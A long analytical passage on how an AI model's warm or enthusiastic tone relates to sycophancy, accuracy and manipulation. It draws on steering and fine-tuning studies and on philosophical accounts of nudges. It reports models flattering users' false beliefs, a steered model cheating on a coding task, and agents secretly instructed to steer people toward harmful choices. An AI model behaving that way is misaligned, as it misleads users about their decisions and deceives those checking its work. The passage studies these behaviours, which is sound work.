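The result is an emotion vector, a direction in which the model's internal state moves when happiness is relevant to the text. The researchers also removed patterns that occur in emotionally neutral text. They checked each vector by looking at which words it makes more likely. The "happy" vector favours "excited", "excitement" and "exciting", so it's closer to enthusiasm than its name suggests. It was also strongly active when the model opened a reply about taking up running again with "Great question!" Anthropic stresses that none of this implies the model feels anything.

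The emotional tone of a reply is largely determined before its first word. The researchers compared the vectors' activity at three points: the end of the user's message, just before the reply, and during the reply's first 20 or so tokens (words or pieces of words). Activity just before the reply predicted activity during it better (a correlation of 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59). They tested only eight messages. In one, the user had put all of their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker had recommended, and the reply began "I'm concerned about this decision." So the quality of a plan can affect the model's tone before it starts writing.

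### Less flattery, more harshness

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers steered the model, pushing its internal state along a vector while it worked, as Sun and colleagues did with valence and arousal. A strength of 0.1 adds a vector about a tenth the usual length of the internal state, and a strength of −0.1 subtracts it. The researchers steered the model during a test in which users express very unlikely beliefs, and scored its replies for sycophancy and unnecessary harshness.

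| Steering | Sycophancy | Harshness |
|---|---|---|
| Add "happy", "loving" or "calm" | Rises | No clear rise reported |
| Subtract "happy", "loving" or "calm" | Falls | Rises |
| Add "angry", "afraid" or "desperate" | Mixed | Rises |

In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely explained how people remember coincidences and forget misses, suggested sealing a dated painting in front of a witness, and acknowledged that the user's fear was real. With "loving" added, it told the user, "Your art connects past, present and future in ways beyond understanding," and ended with a yellow heart emoji. With "loving" subtracted, it rejected the belief more bluntly. With "calm" subtracted, it swore at the user and demanded in capital letters that they see a psychiatrist.

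Since "calm" raised sycophancy as "happy" did, the cause seems to be positive emotion in general rather than high energy. If so, a developer who replaces "Oh, a café!!" with calm approval will make the assistant sound less excited but no more critical.

A similar trade-off appears when developers change only the instructions. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A prompt to prioritise accuracy made all eight less sycophantic, but it also made seven colder towards users who deserved some acknowledgement. In a smaller test with four of the models, a version of the prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still made two colder.

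A model can avoid flattery without being harsh. Claude's unsteered reply about the paintings was kind and also disagreed with the user. Steering is a crude way to change a model because it pushes the whole internal state in one direction, and a better method might reduce flattery without adding harshness.

Anthropic also used the same emotion vectors to compare Sonnet 4.5 with its base model. Just before a reply, Sonnet 4.5 had less activity along the "enthusiastic", "exuberant" and "playful" vectors, and more along "reflective", "brooding" and "gloomy". When a user called the assistant "basically perfect", the base model said it was flattered, while Sonnet 4.5 disagreed and said such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable".

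The training that turns a base model into an assistant doesn't inevitably make it more enthusiastic. OpenAI's update made its model more enthusiastic, while Anthropic's training made its model gloomier, which suggests that the result depends on what each company rewards. The Anthropic comparison covers everything the company did after the base model, so it can't isolate the effect of raters' preferences. A gloomier assistant isn't obviously better calibrated, since users may also read meaning into a flat tone.

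### Training models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained models to sound warmer and measured the effect on their answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations with more empathy, informality and validating language, telling it to preserve the meaning and the facts. They compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals. They then fine-tuned five models (trained them a little further) on the rewritten conversations and tested them on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

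The original models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. The table shows how many more the warm models got wrong.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors in the warm models |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11 points |
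| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The paper's abstract gives a much higher range, 10 to 30 percentage points. These averages are all far below 30, and the increase for plain questions is below 10 on each of the four tests (from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine). The abstract's range seems to describe the worst combinations of model, test and message, so 7 points is a better summary for an ordinary question, and 11 or 12 for a question that comes with a false belief.

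The university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), changes the unit and refers to 10 to 30 per cent more mistakes, which would be too low. The average relative increase was about 60 per cent, equivalent to a model going from 12 wrong answers in 100 to 19.

To test whether any further training on these conversations would have done the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be "cold", meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Cold training mostly did no harm. Its effect ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer, and the cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout. The warm models also kept their scores on general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Putting the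 instructions for warmth in a system prompt, without training, had effects similar to those of warm training, but smaller and less consistent.

### Whether warmth is to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the cold control isn't enough. They added a comparison with models fine-tuned on the same conversations without rewriting, using three small models and a larger set of 15,870 conversations. Training on the unaltered replies lowered test scores about as much as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. One model's score on a trivia test fell by 14 points after training on unaltered replies and by 5 after training on warm ones. Another model's score on a test of common misconceptions fell by 9 points after either kind of training. They conclude that the declines come mainly from training on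 conversations that don't resemble the tests.

The two results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Shi and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), while Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on larger models. Further training on old ChatGPT replies may harm small models whatever the tone, while warmth itself may harm larger ones. Training the larger models on the unaltered replies would settle much of the dispute, but nobody has done this yet.

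Both controls also have weaknesses. For GPT-4o, Ibrahim and colleagues had to use a lower learning rate for cold training than for warm training, and the cold version may have changed less for that reason alone. On the sycophancy test that Shi and colleagues used, the original models already gave the sycophantic answer about 95% of the time, so warmth could hardly increase that rate.

Some of Shi and colleagues' results suggest that warmth can make a model less honest. One of their tests measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In all six comparisons, models trained to be warm about everything were less honest on this test than models trained to vary their tone by subject. The test has only 125 questions, so some of the differences could be noise.

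The evidence is fairly good that warmth training made the models Ibrahim and colleagues tested more likely to accept a user's false beliefs. The size of the effect is much less certain, because some of it may come from the extra training rather than the warmth.

### Changing tone without changing judgement

An editor can change the tone of a single budget analysis without changing any figures. GPT-4o did roughly the same to the 3,667 training replies, but models trained on them still made more mistakes on new questions.

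One possible reason is that people who want to sound kind often soften bad news or avoid contradicting someone when they write, so a model that learns their style may also pick up their evasions. In an example from the press release, a user asks whether the moon landings were real. The warm model, which nobody had trained to doubt the landings, answered that "some folks believe they were authentic" while others have doubts.

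The order of writing could make this worse, because an endorsement follows "Oh, a café!!" more naturally than a warning does. If the tone is largely settled before the reply begins, the model has to fit its stated assessment to an opening it wrote before going through the budget. Models that reason privately before answering may be less affected, though these studies didn't test this.

Judgement can also change with no visible change in tone. Anthropic gave Claude a programming task that it couldn't complete honestly. Without steering, the model cheated 30% of the time. With the "desperate" vector added at a strength of 0.05, it cheated every time, and its writing showed no clear sign of desperation. A developer who checks only whether replies sound measured could miss a change like this.

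### From warmth to enthusiasm

None of these experiments trained a model to be enthusiastic about users' plans, but the warm models probably learned some enthusiasm too. When asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina, one began "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together", which is more excited than caring, and went on to support the myth. Anthropic's "happy" vector, which promotes words of excitement, also raised sycophancy.

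Enthusiasm for a plan may be even harder to separate from judgement than warmth is. Doctors, teachers and friends often write kindly when they give bad news, so a model has plenty of examples of warm disagreement to learn from. But people rarely sound thrilled about a plan they expect to fail. A model that learns to sound thrilled about every plan to open a café would therefore have few examples of sounding that way while advising someone not to sign the lease. The easiest way to make the tone fit would be to judge the plan more favourably.

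However, an assistant can be enthusiastic without expecting the plan to succeed. It can be excited about working through the numbers, or about an unusual idea that it expects to lose money. People write this way about puzzles and experiments. The damage from warmth grew when users sounded sad but not significantly when they sounded happy, and people who ask about a new café are more often happy. If the main problem is reluctance to hurt someone who is already upset, enthusiasm might do less harm than warmth.

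To find out, researchers could repeat the warmth study with replies rewritten to be enthusiastic, using the cold and unaltered versions as controls. The test questions should include plans with a known flaw, such as a budget that omits the winter months. If the enthusiastic model's replies mentioned the flaw as often as the others, developers could treat enthusiasm as mostly a matter of style.

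## When tone is a nudge and when it is manipulation

An assistant's tone can influence a decision without giving the user any reason to change her mind. Economists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about when this influence is acceptable. Most have written about governments, employers or other people, but many of their arguments also apply to an assistant that sounds excited about a café.

The mildest name for this kind of influence is a nudge. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defined it as any aspect of how a choice is presented that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing their economic incentives. It must also take little effort or money to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food isn't, because it removes an option.

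Tone fits most of this definition. The reply "Oh, a café!!" leaves the user free to keep her job and doesn't change the $50,000 cost of the fit-out. It is less clear that tone changes behaviour predictably, since the experiments that came closest to changing only tone found small, inconsistent or no effects. If tone doesn't affect decisions, it isn't a nudge, even if the developer intended it as one.

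### Whether any tone is neutral

In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) argued that people who present choices often can't avoid influencing them. In their example, a cafeteria director notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could start with the food she thinks will leave customers best off, choose the order at random, start with the most fattening food, or try to give people what they would have chosen anyway. Hardly anyone would defend the random order or the fattening one. The last option may be impossible, however respectful it sounds, because if choices depend on the order, there may be no fact about what people would have chosen anyway.

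A developer has much the same options. She can choose the tone she thinks serves users best, vary it at random, use whichever tone makes the most money, or match what users want. Matching is difficult for the same reason as in the cafeteria, because a user may want more excitement because an excited reply has just raised her hopes. A flat tone is also a nudge if it predictably puts people off their plans, and so is an even tone if it predictably makes people more cautious.

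But the argument is weaker for tone than for the order of food, because a user may reasonably take an assistant's excitement as evidence that her plan is good, while an apple's place in the line is no evidence of how it tastes. The excitement can mislead her, so a developer choosing a tone has to consider whether it gives a false impression as well as where it pushes people.

A developer can also come closer to neutrality than a cafeteria director can. No single reply is neutral, because a user can read something into any tone. But if the developer has the assistant use the same even tone for good plans and bad ones, and the user knows this, the user can't infer from the tone whether her plan is good.

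Even where some influence is unavoidable, people aren't free to use it however they like. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) gives the example of a man riding a packed subway car to a job interview. He can't help bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't excuse deliberately bumping a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, a company isn't entitled to choose the tone that gets users to spend the most just because users will react to any tone.

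### Whether users stay in control

In a 2010 essay quoted by Collins (2018) in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object to nudges even when the person benefits. They distinguish freedom, the options people have, from autonomy, the control people have over their own evaluations and deliberation. An employer who sets up a voluntary pension plan adds an option, but designing the plan around workers' known weaknesses in judgement takes over some of their deliberation without changing their options. Hausman and Welch think this can be worse than open constraint. A driver who wears a seat belt because the law requires it at least knows why she is wearing it. In a passage quoted by Gingerich (2015), they call attempts to undermine people's control over their deliberation "prima facie as threatening to liberty" as open coercion.

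They make an exception for unavoidable influence, though they still distinguish accidental from deliberate influence. They also admit that a good argument may succeed only because of "the softness of our smile", which nearly describes an assistant's tone. They answer that the aim still matters. Someone who smiles while explaining a lease is offering reasons, unless the smile is meant to keep you from reading it.

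Sunstein and Thaler's partial reply is that people often have no settled preferences about unfamiliar choices, so a nudge has less to override. This is reasonable for the order of salads, but less reassuring for someone who has never run a business, because the less settled her view is, the more tone can determine her choice.

Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, answers the objection with a narrower definition, under which an influence is a nudge only if the person could easily resist it. She must be able to notice the pressure and stop herself from going along with it, and neither the influence nor her circumstances may seriously weaken those abilities. Stress, fatigue, time pressure and deference to authority can all weaken them. If an influence leaves the options open but is hard to resist, Saghai calls it a prod.

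His example of an influence that fails the test is a television advert for a drug, in which a monotonous voice reads out the side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people. The excited café reply similarly surrounds the possible loss of the user's savings with exclamation marks. But the reply is probably easier to resist, because she can reread the sentence about her savings, whereas the advert keeps moving. A user reading the reply at midnight, exhausted by her job, may respond more like the television viewer.

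Saghai also cites evidence that people tend to notice an influence when it conflicts with a firm preference, but seldom examine one that feels right. If so, a woman who longs to open a café will notice a flat reply and may well argue with it, but she may never ask how an excited reply affected her judgement, because it feels right. A flat reply can still do harm, because she can notice it and lose heart anyway.

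One difficulty is that an influence that changes many decisions is unlikely to be easy to resist. Saghai could answer that people often go along with a nudge because they don't much mind, as when they take the first salad in the line. But people do mind about their savings, so if tone changed many decisions as large as this one, that would be a reason to think it was more than a nudge.

Saghai's test also doesn't cover people with no preference, because it depends on whether the person could resist if she didn't want to go along. If a user can't choose between a café and a bakery, "Ooh, a bakery!!" might create a preference. Saghai doesn't count this as a nudge, but he doesn't conclude that it is wrong.

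### Whether it helps to tell people

Another way to protect users is to make the influence visible. In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) points out that a government can be open about the type of influence it uses without people being able to spot each instance. Even if it announced a programme of subliminal images, people still couldn't see a particular image without special equipment. But in a rearranged cafeteria, a watchful customer could notice the order of the food and work out the intention behind it. Bovens requires only that everyone could do this in principle. He doesn't demand a sign beside the food, since these techniques "work best in the dark".

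Tone only partly meets this standard. Anyone can see the exclamation marks, but even a watchful user can't tell from one reply whether the assistant sounds excited because the plan is good, because it sounds this way about every plan, or because excited users buy subscriptions. To find out, she would have to submit other plans and compare the replies. Since she can do that, tone is closer to the cafeteria than to the subliminal image, though detecting its influence takes much more watchfulness than it does in the cafeteria.

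Experiments on defaults suggest that nudges can still work when people know about them. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) had people fill in a hypothetical form about the medical care they would want if they became too ill to decide, with one option preselected. The default still influenced people after the researchers told them about it and let them choose again. Bruns and colleagues (2018), in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, reached a similar conclusion about a default contribution to climate protection.

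Disclosure might affect tone differently than it affects defaults. A default can work through inertia, which an explanation doesn't remove, but much of tone's influence probably comes from what people infer from it. A user who knows that her assistant is excited about nearly everything can stop drawing conclusions from its excitement. The excitement could still affect her mood, as the computer's praise did for people in Fogg and Nass's guessing game who knew it was unearned.

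The disclosure is also more useful if it states how often the assistant sounds enthusiastic. A user who reads "This assistant sounds enthusiastic about nine plans in ten" knows how much to discount its enthusiasm for hers. She learns almost nothing from "This assistant may express enthusiasm," since she can see that for herself.

### Four accounts of manipulation

People mostly use the word "manipulation" as a criticism, but philosophers disagree about what it means. Four accounts are especially useful for judging enthusiasm.

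In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) starts from the idea that manipulating someone means leading them astray. He describes belief, desire and emotion as levers, each with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should fit what the person believes she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. Hope, for instance, suits someone who wants something and believes it is likely. A person acts manipulatively when they try to move one of someone's levers away from its ideal setting.

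An excited reply could do this without making any false statements, by giving the user more hope than her budget justifies or by focusing her attention on opening day and away from the slow winter months. Noggle includes certain tones of voice among the ways to create a false impression without asserting anything.

The ideal settings are the ones the influencer believes are ideal. Noggle defends this by comparing manipulation with lying. If I tell you something false that I believe, I'm not lying. Likewise, a friend who is sincerely thrilled by a bad café is misjudging it, not manipulating anyone. Noggle accepts that this holds even for a sincere advertiser, though he seems to doubt that there are any. He also allows emotional influence in the right direction. If you describe starving children vividly so that I give their suffering the weight you think it deserves, he calls that "non-rational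 counselling".

Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls a statement or action manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He objects to manipulation because it disrespects people's autonomy and dignity, and because the resulting choices may benefit the manipulator instead of them. The excited café reply gives the user a break-even figure and a warning, so it engages her reflection to some extent, while "A café!! Do it!!" gives her nothing to think about. The definition is hard to apply because "sufficiently" leaves open how many facts are needed to offset a given amount of excitement.

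Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes them, the person isn't consciously aware of how someone is influencing her and couldn't easily become aware of it. The excited tone is obvious, but its effect on her estimate of the café's chances may not be, so whether the tone is manipulative depends on whether the tone itself or its effect has to be hidden. The main objection to this account is that nagging and guilt trips are obvious and still seem manipulative.

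Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition resembles Noggle's but adds a condition about the person's interests. She defines manipulation as directly influencing someone so that the person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them, in ways that are typically or probably not in the person's self-interest. Her definition covers only influence that has an effect, while Noggle's also covers failed attempts.

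Moti Gorin offers a fifth possibility, that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. This definition helps in judging an assistant that is excited about everything. When a user brings it a good plan, its excitement fits the plan only by coincidence. On Barnhill's account, nothing has gone wrong, because the user ends up with about the right amount of hope. On Gorin's account, the process is still faulty, but it counts as manipulation only if someone made it that way deliberately.

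Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation is always wrong. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, uses the word for many harmless ways of easing social life, such as calming someone's insecurities. He might call "I'm happy to help!" mildly manipulative and see no problem with it. A more common view is that manipulation is wrong unless there is a good enough reason for it.

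### Manipulation without intent

Noggle and Gorin both hold that manipulation requires an intention, and it isn't obvious that an assistant has any. If it sounds excited because raters slightly preferred excited replies, perhaps nobody meant to influence anyone. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) divides the question into incentives, intent, covertness and harm to make it manageable.

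A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. To find such incentives, researchers can draw a diagram of what causes what, and look for paths from the system's output to its reward that pass through the user's state of mind. For an assistant trained on users' ratings, one path could be:

$$\text{excited reply} \rightarrow \text{pleased user} \rightarrow \text{high rating} \rightarrow \text{reward}$$

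The path shows that pleasing the user is rewarded, but the assistant may not have learned to do it. Training may have been too short, or another reward may have outweighed this one.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, without claiming that it has a mind. One sign of intent would be that the system adapts to keep its influence when circumstances change. A researcher could tell an assistant in some conversations that the user is about to rate the reply, and in others that no rating will follow. If its replies were consistently more excited before a rating, the difference would be hard to dismiss as an accident of style. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses the same idea to interpret the Act's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques, separating incidental effects from a systematic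 pattern.

Covertness is how unaware the person is of the attempt to influence her. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence is persuasion if she is aware of it and agrees to it, and coercion if she is aware of it but doesn't agree. The claim about coercion seems hasty, because a user who notices that her assistant has turned cold toward her, and resents it, can still sign the lease.

Whether an excited reply harms a user depends on what it is compared with. By one definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Without the excited reply, the user might have got an even-toned one, asked a friend or asked nobody. The excited reply could be harmful compared with an even-toned reply and helpful compared with asking nobody.

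Michael Klenk's account of manipulation requires less intent than Noggle's. He sees manipulators as careless because they use whatever method works, without regard for whether it reveals reasons to the other person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a related option, which is to blame designers who didn't take enough care to prevent manipulative behaviour. This suits language models well, because the company can be the careless one. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 could then count as manipulative even though OpenAI hadn't set out to flatter anyone, because the company released it despite testers' unease about its tone.

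When researchers give an assistant a hidden aim, it often uses pleasant emotions to pursue it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical financial or emotional decisions with an AI agent. One agent tried to help, and the others had secret instructions to steer people towards a harmful option. In the financial scenarios, about 60% of decisions shifted towards a harmful option with the manipulative agents, compared with 28% with the helpful one (36% in the paper's abstract). In the emotional scenarios, the rates were about 42% and 13%.

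One of the manipulative agents also had a list of psychological tactics. It used "pleasure induction" most often, in 46% of its replies about emotional decisions and 30% of those about financial ones. At least three quarters of the people who talked with a manipulative agent still found it helpful, so the experiment shows that an agent can have a pleasant manner and a harmful aim. But it gives little evidence of how much the manner influenced people's decisions, because the agents also used diversion and invented facts, and the one with the list changed decisions no more than the one without it.

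### Whether enthusiasm is dishonest if nothing is felt

"I'd love to go through the numbers with you!" sounds like a report of a feeling, so it may deceive the user if the assistant feels nothing. One of the conditions that the political theorist Keith Dowding proposes for honest persuasion in a democracy forbids appeals to emotions the persuader doesn't share. Applied strictly to a system without feelings, this condition would rule out expressing sympathy for a bereaved user as well as excitement about a café.

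That seems too strict, because not everyone takes such phrases literally. People write "I am delighted to enclose the form" without delight, and readers don't feel cheated. Carroll and colleagues describe the usual definition of deception as involving an intent to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false. A user who takes "I'd love to" as a polite formula hasn't acquired a false belief about the assistant's feelings, but a user who thinks the assistant will be disappointed if she gives up may well have, and she might go ahead with the café partly for its sake. The risk therefore depends on what users believe, and a developer can reduce it by having the assistant write "Let's go through the numbers!" instead.

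For her savings, what the excitement implies about the plan matters more than whether the assistant feels it. "Oh, a café!!" can suggest that this plan is unusually promising, and that suggestion can be false either way.

One workable test is to compare the assistant's tone with the same model's assessment of the plan when it is presented as a stranger's. Someone pastes the same budget into a new conversation, says it is the work of a person they don't know, and asks how likely the café is to survive for two years. They repeat this several times because answers vary. If the model puts the chance at about 20% but replies to the owner in the tone it normally uses for plans it rates at 70%, its tone doesn't match its own assessment, and the likely cause is something about the owner or her message.

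The assessment for a stranger also helps apply Noggle's definition of manipulation, which depends on what the influencer thinks is fitting. When the influencer is a language model, that assessment is a reasonable substitute for the influencer's view. Sharma and colleagues compared feedback on poems in much the same way.

The stranger's version should leave out the owner's hopes but keep every fact that bears on the café's chances, such as ten years of managing a restaurant. The test can only detect inconsistency between tone and assessment. If the model overrates all cafés, its excitement will match its assessment, and both will be wrong. A mismatch also doesn't prove manipulation, because the assistant might be excited about an odd idea that it openly expects to fail.

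### Five replies about a café

The accounts disagree most clearly about particular cases. In each of these, the facts in the reply are accurate.

- **Earned excitement.** The model rates the plan highly when a stranger submits it, and sounds excited when the owner does.
- **Inflated excitement.** The model gives the stranger's version a 20% chance, and sounds just as excited to the owner.
- **Strategic flatness.** The model again gives the plan a 20% chance. The developer has secretly instructed it to sound flat about risky plans so that people will drop them.
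- **Excitement that sells a subscription.** The plan is good, but the assistant sounds excited only when the user is about to run out of free messages, because excited users are more likely to pay.
- **Requested encouragement.** The owner has signed the lease and opens tomorrow. She asks the assistant to cheer her on.

| | Noggle | Sunstein | Hidden influence | Barnhill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned excitement | No | No, if the reply gives her enough to think about | Possibly, if she can't tell how the tone affects her | No |
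| Inflated excitement | Yes, if it is an attempt to raise her hopes too far | Depends on whether she still weighs the warning | Probably | Yes, if it works |
| Strategic flatness | No | Probably | Yes | Probably not |
| Excitement that sells | Yes, if it is meant to make paying seem more important than it is | Probably | Yes | Only if it works and paying is bad for her |
| Requested encouragement | No | No | No | No |

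Inflated excitement comes closest to clear manipulation, even though every sentence in the reply is true. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about real, recent crashes. The excited reply instead makes real risks seem smaller. But if nobody intended that effect, Noggle would have to call it a mistake. Klenk could still call it manipulation, because the assistant sounds excited whether or not the owner has reason to be hopeful.

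The accounts disagree most about strategic flatness. The developer thinks the owner is too hopeful and wants to lower her hopes to what the evidence supports. Noggle counts this as counselling, and Barnhill would probably agree that it doesn't make the owner's emotions worse. But the owner doesn't know about the instruction, and the tone gives her nothing to evaluate. The hidden-influence account seems more persuasive here, mainly because the assistant could easily write instead, "I think this will probably fail, because you need 90 customers a day and the street is quiet in winter."

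The flatness could also work as pressure. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug, and the patient agrees in order to keep the relationship pleasant. They count this as manipulation even though the doctor hides nothing. A user who drops a plan because she misses her assistant's usual friendliness is in a similar position. And if a bank ran the assistant and wanted her to keep her $80,000 in its savings account, we could also no longer read the flatness charitably.

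The stranger test would miss excitement that sells a subscription, because the plan is good and the tone fits it. To catch it, a tester would have to compare replies to the same plan before and after the user nears her limit. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user, and that is what happens here. Sunstein raised a similar worry about the use of AI to get people to give up their time and money in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026).

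The assistant's excitement may not sell subscriptions, and it made no clear difference in the travel-planning experiment. Barnhill doesn't count an influence as manipulation unless it has an effect, whereas Noggle counts the attempt. Noggle's view seems better for judging a company, because failing to manipulate people shouldn't excuse it for trying.

All four accounts allow the encouragement the user requested. Bovens sees little to object to when people choose someone to nudge them. The encouragement also meets Carroll and colleagues' standard, because the user is aware of the influence and has agreed to it. It can't lead her to sign the lease, because she already has.

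If she asks for the same encouragement a month earlier, while she is still deciding, it is still not manipulation on the hidden-influence account, because nothing is hidden. But it can be manipulation on Noggle's definition, which makes no exception for consent. If the model gives the café a 20% chance and tries to make her feel that it will succeed, it is moving her hopes away from what its own assessment supports. Bovens makes a related point about people who set up nudges for themselves. Someone on a diet can freely decide to put carrots at the front of the fridge, but their position is still not a reason to eat them when she later takes one because of it. Similarly, the owner can freely ask for cheering, but the cheering gives her no reason to sign.

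## What the tone should depend on

A developer could defend at least four policies for an assistant's tone. The tone could depend on how good the user's idea is. It could stay even, so that only the content of the reply conveys a judgement. It could depend on what the user needs, with candour while she is deciding and encouragement once she has committed. Or the user could choose the tone herself. These policies would often produce different replies to the same café budget.

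### Tone that tracks the merit of the idea

Readers tend to treat an adviser's excitement as evidence, whether or not the adviser intends this, so it might as well be accurate. If an assistant sounds excited only about plans it rates highly, even someone who skims the reply gets some idea of how good it thinks the plan is. Good human advisers do this without trying. A writer can usually tell whether an editor loves her manuscript or is just being polite, and she would be worse off if all editors sounded equally enthusiastic.

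Anthropic already applies this standard to praise. Willison (2026) quotes the company's description of an automatic classifier for detecting sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for guidance. One criterion was whether Claude gave "praise proportional to the merit of ideas". The classifier flagged sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, two subjects where merit is hard to define.

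Praise is easier to hold to this standard than tone is. When the assistant says "Your rent estimate is realistic", the user knows what it is praising and can check the claim. With "Oh, a café!!", she can't tell whether the assistant is reacting to her chance of success, the possible profit, the charm of the idea or her courage in quitting.

### Which kind of merit

Suppose the café has a 30% chance of gaining $200,000 and a 70% chance of losing $80,000. (These numbers are invented too.) Its expected value, the average result over many such cafés, is

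$$0.3 \times \$200{,}000 - 0.7 \times \$80{,}000 = +\$4{,}000$$

Someone who opened a thousand independent cafés like this one would make about $4,000 per café on average. The woman with the plan can open only one, and it will probably wipe out her savings.

Suppose she also wants to print tote bags and sell them at a street fair, with a 30% chance of gaining $50 and a 70% chance of losing $20. This weekend project has the same odds as the café, but the possible gain and loss are 4,000 times smaller.

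| | Café | Weekend project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 30% | 30% |
| Expected value | +$4,000 | +$1 |
| Expected value per dollar at risk | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| Worst outcome | Loses $80,000, all her savings | Loses $20 |

If tone depended only on the chance of success, the assistant would sound equally doubtful about both plans, which seems wrong for the tote bags. It would also sound doubtful about most novels, start-ups and research projects, since most of them fail. If tone depended only on expected value, the assistant would be mildly positive about a plan that will probably ruin her. Basing tone on the worst outcome works for these two plans, but always doing so would make the assistant gloomy about every mortgage.

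Economists usually combine these measures by asking how much each outcome would matter to the person. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that an extra dollar matters less the richer you are. In his version, doubling your wealth is worth the same to you whether you start with $1,000 or $1 million. Suppose the woman has $20,000 besides the savings she would put into the café, so $100,000 in all. The expected change in the value of her wealth to her is then

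$$0.3 \ln\frac{300{,}000}{100{,}000} + 0.7 \ln\frac{20{,}000}{100{,}000} \approx -0.80$$

which makes opening the café about as bad for her as losing $55,000 for certain. By the same formula, the café is worth opening for the money alone only if you have about $2 million. For the tote bags, $500 is enough.

Bernoulli's formula counts only money. It leaves out whether she could get her old job back, whether anyone depends on her income, and what a year of running her own café would be worth to her even if it closed. Fit with the user's aims is arguably the best definition of merit because it can include all of this, but it is also the one the assistant has the least information about, since a budget doesn't show what she would regret later in life.

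So "track the merit of the idea" isn't yet an instruction that a developer could follow. The measures disagree about this café, and tone can't convey the disagreement because it can only be more or less positive. A few sentences can:

> You'll probably lose the money. The possible profit barely justifies the risk for someone who could easily afford to lose $80,000, and you've told me you can't. If you'd still regret not trying, would a smaller version be enough?

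### When the assistant can't judge

Even if a developer settled on one measure, the assistant would still have to estimate it. The café's expected value is positive only if its chance of success is above 28.6%. At 25%, the expected value is −$10,000, and at 35% it is +$18,000. Probably no one could estimate a café's chances to within five percentage points from a pasted budget, so an assistant whose tone followed expected value would often sound pleased or worried because of errors in its estimate.

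Really bad ideas are easier to recognise. Thomas Åstebro studied a Canadian programme in which analysts rated inventions on 37 criteria and gave each a letter grade. Daniel Kahneman recounts in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that only 5 of the 411 projects with the lowest grade reached the market, and none of them succeeded. Of the inventors whose grades clearly predicted failure, 47% kept going, and on average they doubled their losses before giving up. This suggests that an adviser can sometimes be confident enough to say "stop", and that many people will carry on despite a plain verdict. But those analysts specialised in inventions and followed a detailed procedure, so an assistant that has read one hopeful description should be less sure.

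Discouraging a good idea also has a cost. If a discouraging reply stops an owner whose café would have succeeded, she misses out on $200,000, two and a half times the loss from a failed café. If it put off 1,000 people with this plan, 300 would miss out on a total of $60 million, and the other 700 would avoid losing $56 million. By Bernoulli's measure, the discouragement would still benefit most of them, but that doesn't make discouragement automatically safe.

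Some evidence suggests that people who can't decide are already too cautious. For *Heads or Tails* (2021), the economist Steven Levitt invited people to let an online coin toss help with decisions such as whether to quit a job, and recorded more than 20,000 tosses. On important decisions, people whose coin came up for change were more likely to make one, and were happier six months later, than people whose coin came up for leaving things as they were. The participants had volunteered and rated their own happiness, and presumably few of them were risking $80,000. But the coin toss changed what some of them did even though it contained no information about their lives. An assistant's tone could plausibly do the same to someone equally undecided.

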